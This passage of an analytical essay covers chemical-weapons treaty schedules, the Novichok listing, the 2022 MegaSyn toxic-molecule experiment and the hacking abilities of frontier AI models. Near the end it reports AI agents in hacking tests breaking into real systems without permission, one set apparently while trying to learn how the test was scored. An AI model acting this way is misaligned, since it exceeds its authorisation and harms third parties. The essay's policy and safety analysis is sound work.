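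The American government expected its change to create few if any new reports, partly because fluoromonomer producers already fall under the rules for unlisted organic chemicals. That is some reassurance, since inspectors can visit the sites anyway. But the declarations made under those rules give only a site's main activities, the number of plants and a rough range of output, not how much PFIB a plant made.

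A plant that does have to declare its PFIB must give its location, the amounts and what it does with the gas. If it makes more than a tonne a year, inspectors should first visit within a year of the declaration. None of these rules requires the plant to make less PFIB, and they apply only because PFIB is on a list. If the plant gave off an equally poisonous but unlisted gas, it would not have to declare that gas as a by-product.

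### How members change the lists

Article XV contains two procedures for changing the treaty. One, a full amendment, needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the members want it. A majority of all members must vote in favour and none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. These rules make Russia's 2020 call for a formal amendment on police use of chemicals look more suspect, since Russia could have blocked any wording by voting against it.

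Changes to the lists follow an easier procedure:

1. Any member state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who promptly passes it to all the others.
2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates what it would mean for the treaty and reports to all members.
3. Within 90 days of receiving it, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends that members adopt or reject it.
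4. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
5. If anyone objects, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session. It tries to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members, unless they choose another date.

If the Council uses its full 90 days and nobody objects, a new poison is on the list within about a year. One objection cannot block the addition, but it can add months of waiting for the Conference.

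Members first used this procedure to relax a control. Saxitoxin, a poison found in some shellfish, is on Schedule 1, so every shipment between countries required 30 days' notice, even a few milligrams for a medical test. A change that took effect in October 1999 removed the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams. The negotiators' original lists stayed unchanged for another twenty years.

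### The long wait for the Novichoks

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichoks in the early 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute responsible for the work, revealed the secret programme in a newspaper article in September 1992, four months before the Convention opened for signature. The Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. In 2008, by then living in the United States, he published chemical structures for the agents in a memoir, but the schedules still did not list them.

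In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley and Dawn Sturgess found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Sturgess sprayed it on her wrists, fell ill within 15 minutes and died nine days later (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*).

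The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new Schedule 1 entries in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own. According to Costanzi (2020), the three Western governments proposed two broad families of Novichoks, while Russia named several individual agents, some rival Novichok structures from the scientific literature, and two families of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent. *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* (Sanders-Zakre, 2019) reports that on 14 January 2019 the Executive Council backed an expansion of Schedule 1, the first since 1997. The recommendation would have become final by mid-April if every member had accepted it. Instead the matter went to the Conference, which approved two sets of changes on 27 November, effective 7 June 2020.

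The lists gained three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Members had combined most of the two proposals and left out the rival structures.

The listing decision came 27 years after Mirzayanov's first disclosure and 11 years after his memoir. The procedure took about 20 months from the first proposal to the new entries taking effect. Most of the delay came before any government started the procedure, so a faster one would have made little difference.

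The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* points out that Novichoks are toxic chemicals with no legitimate use. The purpose test has therefore covered them since 1997, and the Salisbury attack would have breached the treaty under the old lists too.

Members lacked routine checks on unlisted Novichoks. A defence laboratory could, for example, make one to test gas masks without declaring the facility under the Schedule 1 rules, or send a sample abroad without notifying the OPCW. Read literally, the catch-all phosphorus entry on Schedule 2 already covered some Novichoks, but it treats them as precursors, which a site has to declare only above one tonne a year. That threshold is far too high to be useful for a nerve agent.

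The new entries were out of date within eleven weeks. In August 2020, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny in Russia with another Novichok, which the updated lists did not cover, according to the James Martin Center. Novichoks come in two broad types, depending on whether one branch of the molecule is an amidine or a guanidine. Members had listed whole families of the amidine type but only one chemical of the guanidine type, and the agent used on Navalny was apparently another guanidine. He survived that poisoning, but the frog toxin that European governments blame for his later death was not on the lists either.

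### Does listing a poison advertise it?

Governments left the Novichoks off the lists for so long because officials feared that a listing would force them to regulate the ingredients, according to chemical weapons expert Gregory Koblentz in Law in Action's *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*. They feared that this regulation could burden the chemical industry and might show enemies how to make the agents. For years the United States classified the Novichoks as top secret.

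The history of VX gives this fear some support, since Porton Down's search made little progress until its chemists learned from amiton which molecules to study. For a capable weapons laboratory, identifying the molecules worth studying can be much of the difficulty, and a schedule entry reveals them. Keeping an unpublished agent off the lists could therefore be reasonable.

The argument was much weaker after 2008, when anyone could buy Mirzayanov's book. Other authors had published different structures, so a listing could still have revealed which ones governments believed were correct. But the people most likely to use a Novichok had access to the Soviet programme's work and didn't need a listing to learn what it had made.

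Publishing an agent's ingredients, or precursors, reveals more about how to make it than publishing its structure does. The treaty's members avoided that risk in 2019 by adding no precursors to Schedule 1. The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, did add some to its own list. Its members evidently decided that stopping sales was worth the disclosure.

Secrecy also hinders defence, because doctors facing an unfamiliar poisoning benefit from published research that a state with a secret stockpile can do without. The same account predicted that greater openness about the Novichoks would encourage research on how they work and how to treat their victims.

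On balance, governments could defend their silence about the agents in 1992, but they should have listed them by about 2010. The purpose test made waiting more tolerable, because the ban covered the agents even before they were listed. It may also have made waiting too easy, since no government had to choose between publishing a formula and leaving a weapon legal.

### Does anyone have to report a new poison?

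The treaty contains no general duty to report a newly discovered toxic chemical. Suppose again that a pesticide laboratory makes a few grams of a new nerve agent. The laboratory would not have to tell the OPCW. If the compound belongs to no listed family, the only industrial rule that might apply is the one for unlisted organic chemicals, which starts at tens of tonnes. If it belongs to a Schedule 1 family, the laboratory can rely on the 100-gram research exemption.

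Article IV, which the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *CWC* reproduces, requires a state that discovers chemical weapons after its first declaration to report, secure and destroy them. This duty does not cover the pesticide laboratory's sample, which is not a weapon under the purpose test. Under Article XV, a government "may" propose adding the compound to a schedule, but it does not have to.

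A state must give the OPCW the name and structure of every chemical it keeps for riot control, and must update the list within 30 days of any change. It seems odd that a state has to report a new tear gas for its police but not a new nerve agent in a pesticide company's freezer. This is probably because governments choose their tear gases and can easily list them, whereas chemists make a great many toxic compounds that are never developed further.

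Even after a chemical is listed, states have to reveal little about their earlier work on it. The Convention has no specific rules on what states must declare after the lists change, so in its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) the OPCW derived them from existing rules. States had until 2 October 2020 to declare existing facilities that were working with the new Schedule 1 chemicals and planned to continue in 2021. Their reports on past activities for 2020 had to cover only the period from 7 June, the day the listing took effect. A laboratory that had studied Novichoks for defence for twenty years and stopped on 6 June would have had nothing to declare under these rules.

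The Convention thus has no equivalent of the German decree of 1935. That is partly good, given what the army did with tabun, but it also means that a company with a new nerve agent does not have to warn even the international body whose job is to prevent chemical weapons.

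## Does the treaty reach software that can design poisons?

When a chemist discovers a new nerve agent by making it, the treaty's rules apply to the chemical itself. In 2022 four researchers described a computer search that found thousands of likely poisons without anyone making them. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

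### Six hours of computing

The work began with an invitation to a Swiss conference on science and arms control. Speakers there are asked "What harm could your research do?", according to Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The company's model, MegaSyn, proposed new molecules as possible medicines and avoided any that seemed likely to be toxic. For the experiment, the team changed it to favor toxic molecules instead.

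In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic.

This work was close to the company's normal business. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that block the same enzyme as VX, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Schrader's insecticides, which led to nerve agents, also acted on that enzyme.

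The team did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responded to the team's talk of "likely deadly molecules" with "Well, maybe." A later review of AI in cancer research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, treats the experiment as proof that a drug-design model is easy to redirect, not that the new structures are poisonous. That reading seems right. The model generated VX, whose structure nobody had typed in, which suggests that it was searching in the right area but is weak evidence of how toxic the unfamiliar molecules would be.

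Turning a toxic molecule into a weapon also takes a lot of work, since somebody has to figure out how to make it, keep it stable and deliver it. Brackmann and colleagues point out that routes to the traditional agents are already known and partly published, so a weapons maker would find it easier to use those than to develop a new agent. But a state that wanted a poison its enemies could not detect might think the extra work worthwhile.

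The experiment involved an unplanned capability, MegaSyn's ability to find poisons, which came with its ability to avoid them. It also produced a hazardous finding, the file of structures, which anyone could copy and use without the model.

### A file is not a chemical

Articles I and II of the Convention do not mention software, so it is a matter of interpretation whether they cover a design model or its output. Member states could reasonably disagree on some points.

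A model or a file doesn't fit the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, because neither acts on life processes. One could object that this reading is too literal, since the file may hold the hardest part of the work. A wider reading would not outlaw every toxicology textbook, because most have a permitted purpose. But the purpose test also requires a chemical's quantity to fit its purpose, and a file has no quantity. The declaration rules have the same difficulty, because their thresholds are in grams, kilograms and tonnes.

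Once somebody makes a molecule that software proposed, the treaty's purpose test applies to it as to any other poison.

Epibatidine, the toxin in the Navalny case, also counts as a weapon if someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from a laboratory or a frog, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Chemists have made it in laboratories since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers.

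### Could software be equipment?

Article II also counts equipment as a chemical weapon, but only if it is specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment of chemical munitions and devices. MegaSyn was designed to find medicines. Even a model that an army built to find nerve agents would probably fall outside the definition, because choosing a molecule comes long before anyone uses the munitions or devices.

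A program that controlled the release of gas from a drone would be a stronger candidate for "equipment". It would be designed for the attack itself, and it would be odd if a mechanical timer counted as equipment but the software that replaced it did not. But "equipment" ordinarily means physical things, and the drafters could have added software or technical data. The question may matter little in practice, because the drone itself would probably be a banned device.

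### Development without a laboratory

The treaty does not define "develop," so it is unclear whether an army is already developing a chemical weapon if it uses a design model to choose its next nerve agent but stops before making anything.

There is a fairly strong case that the army's search counts as developing chemical weapons. Article I separately bans producing them, so "develop" would add little if it applied only once a chemical existed. Engineers would normally say an aircraft is in development while it is still a set of drawings. The search might also count as a military preparation, which Article I bans too. But that clause refers to preparations to *use* chemical weapons, and an army with only a list of candidates may be years away from using one.

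A government accused of this could reply that most structures on such a list would never become weapons, and that many might be impossible to make. Its defence scientists might also run exactly the same search for protective purposes, to find out which poisons their detectors would miss. With no stockpile to count, an investigator could rely only on evidence of what the scientists meant to do next.

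The law is not settled, but the better reading is that a state begins development when it starts searching for a poison to use, whether in a laboratory or on a computer. On that reading, the 2022 team did not develop a weapon, because it ran the search to warn people and never tried to make the molecules it found.

### Who counts as an assistant?

Article I forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. This provision is the most likely to cover software, because assistance does not have to involve supplying a chemical. If a state knowingly gave a design model to another country's weapons programme, it would be hard to deny that this was assistance.

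A company that knowingly sold the file of structures to a weapons programme would probably be acting illegally in any country that had faithfully copied the treaty's ban into its own law. It is much less clear whether a company breaks the law by selling access to a stranger who turns out to be making poison, or by putting a model online for anyone to download.

The article does not specify whether a helper has to know what the help is for. The words "in any way" favour a broad reading, under which carelessness might be enough. But that reading would also cover a shop that unknowingly sold flasks to a weapons maker, which the drafters can hardly have intended, so some knowledge must surely be necessary. The text does not settle whether a vendor who ignores several warnings about a customer knows enough to be liable. After Bond's case, American judges might be especially reluctant to convict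 such a vendor under a general ban.

Member states could settle part of this question by voting on what the treaty's words "develop" and "assist" cover, as they did for "law enforcement" in 2021. A vote would not help prove intent, though, because a computer search for toxic molecules leaves no evidence of it.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The Director-General set up a temporary working group on AI. Its 15 members, from 14 member states, worked through 2025. Their 120-page report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026 and makes 16 recommendations.

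By then the 2022 experiment was only one of several concerns. The group described software that plans how to make a molecule, and AI agents that can pursue a broad goal for long periods, trying several approaches at once. In the past, would-be poison makers lacked practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment. The group thought planning software could now make up for some of the missing experience by suggesting reactions and conditions. It also warned that thousands of chemical relatives of known agents might be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

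The group worried about automated laboratories for a different reason. Authorities that look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment may miss someone who uses these laboratories instead of buying either. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiments. The group cited a count of 15 organisations offering such services. A self-driving laboratory also uses AI to choose the next experiment.

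The chemicals still have to be somewhere, though, and a cloud laboratory has premises, staff and an owner, so it may be easier to supervise than a chemist working alone in a rented garage. Much depends on whether the provider checks its customers' identities and records their orders. The group pointed to such controls as a growing complement to traditional monitoring.

It also used "misuse" more broadly than the treaty would, to include accidental misuse of AI through ignorance, lack of skill or too much trust in a machine's answers. A student who follows a program's instructions and accidentally fills a room with poisonous gas has no hostile purpose, so under the purpose test the student has not made a weapon. The Convention offers little in such a case, but a warning on the screen might have prevented the accident.

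### Watching vendors and mapping poisons

Three of the recommendations bear most directly on software that can design poisons.

First, the OPCW should develop a list of warning signs for national authorities. The group's suggestions include unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms and anonymous access for sensitive requests. Such signs would be useful but hard to interpret. A company looking for Alzheimer's drugs, such as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, has good reason to ask about molecules that block the same enzyme as VX, so its ordinary work could trigger a warning. Someone who runs an open-source tool at home sends no queries for a vendor to notice.

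The group also wanted the OPCW to keep a current list of vendors whose AI tools plan chemical syntheses, especially vendors that give the public unchecked access. The OPCW would then "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks among these companies and encourage them to govern their products actively. Elsewhere the group discussed firmer measures, such as verifying users' identities, blocking requests for especially hazardous chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Some of these ideas came from proposals about biology. The group presented them as possible practices for vendors and did not recommend making them compulsory.

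The boldest recommendation was that the OPCW should explore using AI to work out which molecules similar to known agents might be dangerous, how someone might make them from uncontrolled chemicals, and how inspectors could detect them. This work would resemble the 2022 experiment, but with a protective purpose and more follow-up.

Such a map could help fill the gaps in the inspectors' databases, since a program can propose candidates faster than a committee can. But the map would also be hazardous, and more useful to a weapons maker than the 2022 file, because it would include production routes. The recommendation does not cover who would hold the map or which governments could see it. If it leaked, it could give a weapons programme a lead to new agents, as amiton did for Porton Down. The work still seems worth doing if the OPCW keeps the results on a closed system and gives inspectors the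 information they need for detection but not the production routes.

None of the 16 recommendations would place new legal duties on AI developers, amend the treaty or add chemicals to the schedules. Eight concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for tasks such as processing declarations and training inspectors in simulated factories. The group accepted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thought the organisation could contribute to certification standards.

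Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, say the group's analysis was "policy-neutral" and left political questions to the Director-General and member states, which explains some of its caution. But the group's terms of reference included the question of which existing safeguards could be used or developed further to prevent misuse, so it could have recommended something firmer than raising awareness.

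### The response from member states

When the Director-General addressed the Executive Council on 10 March 2026, the report was already online, but the OPCW's scientific advisers still had to formally adopt it and he then had to endorse it. Eighteen delegations spoke about emerging technologies at that session. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists the speakers but records no decision on the subject.

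The European Union welcomed the findings and called for experts to monitor AI continuously. Its statement, delivered by Cyprus's ambassador (Attas, 2026, *Statement of the European Union*), offered more voluntary funding but did not ask for new rules. South Korea had also spoken in general terms before the report came out. In *The 30th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), it welcomed AI as a tool for peaceful chemistry and verification but warned that AI could create new risks.

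A workshop in Hangzhou, China, followed in September 2026, and the annual conference of member states followed in November. Governments that want vendors to check their customers can require it in their own law without waiting for a treaty amendment.

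## Do AI systems acquire dangerous capabilities that nobody aimed for?

The team that used drug-design software to search for poisons in 2022 did so deliberately. A rule about purposes is harder to apply to a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is working on something else. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported such a case on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was very good at breaking into computers. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this.

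### Claude Mythos Preview

Breaking into a computer usually takes two skills: finding a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden, such as copying a secret file. Attackers prize zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, because nobody has fixed them. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's technical report on its model Mythos Preview, the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

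Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this task into a formal test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors.

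The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates frontier models, then ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

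The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Mythos Preview failed on another simulated network, Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version got through Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

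Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, although its safety policy did not require this. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before other models matched its abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations, and says Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits.

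In June Anthropic released the successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block hacking tasks. Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. By September the general version could search source code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, but direct access to the less restricted version still required vetting.

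Anthropic could make these choices because the model had never left the company's control, whereas ICI had sold amiton to farmers for years before withdrawing it.

### Where did the skill come from?

Anthropic described the model's hacking ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because repairing a security flaw requires understanding how somebody could exploit it, and a model that can work alone for hours on a software project can do the same on an attack. Schrader's insecticide research overlapped with weapons research in a similar way.

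*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further and says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own wording is narrower. A company could truthfully say it had not explicitly trained a model to attack software, even if it had trained the model on thousands of programming tasks that included fixing security flaws.

Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher outside the company suggested instead that Anthropic had probably trained the model directly on hacking, through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. This works best when a computer can check success automatically, and hacking suits it almost perfectly because a computer can check, for example, whether the model obtained a secret file. Free software provides many practice targets. Anthropic also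 already had hacking tests, built for safety, that it could have turned into training tasks.

The researcher's main evidence was that the gains were largest in hacking, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. The researcher had no inside information and called the idea highly speculative.

No public evidence settles the matter. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public web text, other datasets and text generated by other models. In it, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify in the model's overall abilities to human research. It keeps the details of that research secret, though outside reviewers have seen more. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows that better evidence exists, because the company reviews its reinforcement-learning tasks before training for ones that a model could cheat on or that might reward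 it for seeking power. Someone with access to those tasks could count how many involved attacking software.

Anthropic's statement is probably true as worded, since many of its employees would know if it were false. But it reveals little about how much related training the model received, and the outside researcher may well be right about that.

The researcher also predicted that open models, which anyone can download, would reach a similar level within a year, because the main obstacle was building the practice tasks, not the size of the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 approached that level within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10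 months in 2025, but cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the latest jumps.

Even if the prediction comes true, that won't show which of the two explanations is right. If general progress produces hacking skill, other developers' systems should acquire it too.

### How big was the jump?

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reaches different conclusions about Mythos's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

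Anthropic was right about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some of the disagreement arose because several comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Some older tests had also become so easy that they no longer separated the two models.

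Harder tests showed a wide gap between Mythos Preview and older models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 898 flaws in real software, all since fixed. With a limit of two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing, so they may just have looked harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's advantages in this area were probably that it raised fewer false alarms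 and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

This fits either account of the training. A model that had practised writing exploits would improve sharply at them, but so might a model that had become a little more reliable at everything, because writing an exploit takes a long chain of steps.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers had been arguing for years about whether AI systems gain abilities in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. In one example, language models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly. If dangerous abilities emerged this way, a developer could test a small model, find none, and have no warning that a larger model would have them.

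Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had created many of these jumps. A test that marks a sum wrong unless every digit is right gives no credit for getting closer. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

The arithmetic behind this is short. If a model completes each step of a task with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. For an attack with 32 steps, like The Last Ones, this gives:

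| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 per cent hardly changes the chance of completing the whole attack, while raising it from 95 to 98 per cent nearly triples that chance. Real attacks don't fit this calculation exactly, because some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again, but AISI's results show a roughly similar pattern. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, which looks like steady progress, but what looks like a new ability also appeared, as complete takeovers rose from none to 3 in 10 attempts.

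Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a different score can make such a jump easier to predict, but the jump can still be harmful. If a model takes over a company's network, the damage is the same even if the previous model got halfway.

Later research has supported parts of both positions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could forecast from weaker models. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale.

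Forecasters expected AI to get better at hacking, but it has improved faster than they predicted. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth from about threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well.

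A model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester uses. Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's simulated networks when it reached the limit on how much text it could process per attempt. A laboratory that tests with little computing power may therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability that a determined attacker could bring out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still listed sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its safety assessment.

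### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, even people whose job was to measure these abilities were underestimating them. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

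Two OpenAI models broke in anyway, and an older one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its simulated networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

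AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public could not get the same attack just by asking. The models also faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more starting access than AISI had intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, also found limits. The model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges against real systems, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

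OpenAI was less surprised than AISI. In August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model reaching the company's highest danger rating for hacking. Eight months after Mythos Preview, a developer could prepare for a very strong hacking model.

### Harm before release

Dangerous abilities can also cause harm while developers are still measuring them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The break-in happened before any release, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late.

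Other developers and testers had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other people's systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the cases, which the company found while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

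AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the government institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission.

Tabun first harmed Schrader and his assistant, in their own laboratory. A model connected to the internet can harm strangers anywhere, even when the developer is only testing how dangerous it is. Testing, the most obvious remedy for unplanned capabilities, therefore needs its own precautions.

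### Unplanned or unforeseeable?

People often treat "nobody planned it" and "nobody could have known" as the same excuse. For AI models they need different evidence.

The most useful evidence of whether a developer planned an ability would be the practice tasks used in training, with a record of what each one rewarded and when the developer added it. Internal targets would also help, because a team trying to raise its model's hacking score is aiming for hacking skill, whatever the developer later announces. A developer could also save copies of the model throughout training and test them all. A jump in the hacking score soon after the model began practising attacks would suggest targeted training, while a score that rose along with ordinary programming skill would support Anthropic's explanation. The best experiment would be to train a smaller model twice, with and without the suspect tasks,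 and compare the results.

Whether an ability was foreseeable depends on what the developer knew before it appeared. The evidence would include forecasts, test plans, security preparations and the results of earlier models. Some of this is public for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 could already find flaws in Firefox and had occasionally exploited them, and AISI had published a steep upward trend by February. Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide use inside the company on 24 February.

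So Anthropic may not have planned the ability, but it could foresee that its next model would be better at hacking. The size of the improvement was much harder to predict, as AISI's forecasts show. Since April 2026, every frontier developer has had good reason to expect that general progress will also make its models better at hacking.

A rule against hostile purposes would probably clear Anthropic under either explanation, because it would cover the intent to hurt someone, not the intent to create a dangerous ability. Even if the company did train Mythos Preview on attacks, it could have done so to help defenders, much as a laboratory may make a little nerve agent to test gas masks. It then gave the model to people who repair software.

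The cause matters more for rules that apply earlier in development. If models become good hackers only when developers train them on attacks, a government could regulate that training and leave other developers alone. If models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, such a rule would miss the most capable ones. It would also be easy to evade, because a developer who wanted a hacking model could train it heavily on security repairs and call the result an accident. An official would need the training records to prove otherwise.

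The chemical treaty's declaration rules avoid this argument, because unwanted by-products such as PFIB count too. The purpose test offers no such shortcut.

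## Could a ban on purposes work for AI?

A version of the Convention's purpose test for AI might read:

Nobody may hold an AI system with a dangerous capability unless (a) they hold it for a permitted purpose and (b) its form, access and safeguards fit that purpose.

"Form" means what the holder has. A developer has the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers. A customer usually has only an account on the developer's service. "Access" means who can use the system. "Safeguards" include refusals, filters, monitoring and isolation from the internet.

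This rule would apply to a model whether or not its developer planned the capability. The developer would have done nothing wrong by discovering an unplanned one.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, propose a stricter definition, under which an AI system is weaponized if somebody intentionally uses it to do harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do harm, whatever its developer intended. They add the second part because intent is hard to prove, and a rule that applies only after intent is proven prevents little. Taken literally, the second part would make Claude Mythos Preview a weapon even while the Linux Foundation was using it to repair software. The Convention avoids that result by listing permitted purposes, and a rule for AI would need a list too.

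Their definition is more helpful on how close to harm a system must be before a rule applies. The system must be able to cause harm immediately or after cheap modifications, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count.

For a model that can hack, the permitted purposes would presumably include writing software, defending computers, testing and research. Whether to permit spying would be harder to settle. The Convention's members could leave chemical warfare off their list of permitted purposes because they had agreed to give it up. Governments have not agreed to stop hacking one another, and they would probably demand an exception for their armies and intelligence agencies. The rule could still bind companies and individuals, but it would then look more like a criminal law than an arms control treaty.

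### One model, four holders

Suppose a model can find flaws in software and write working exploits for them, and four different holders have it.

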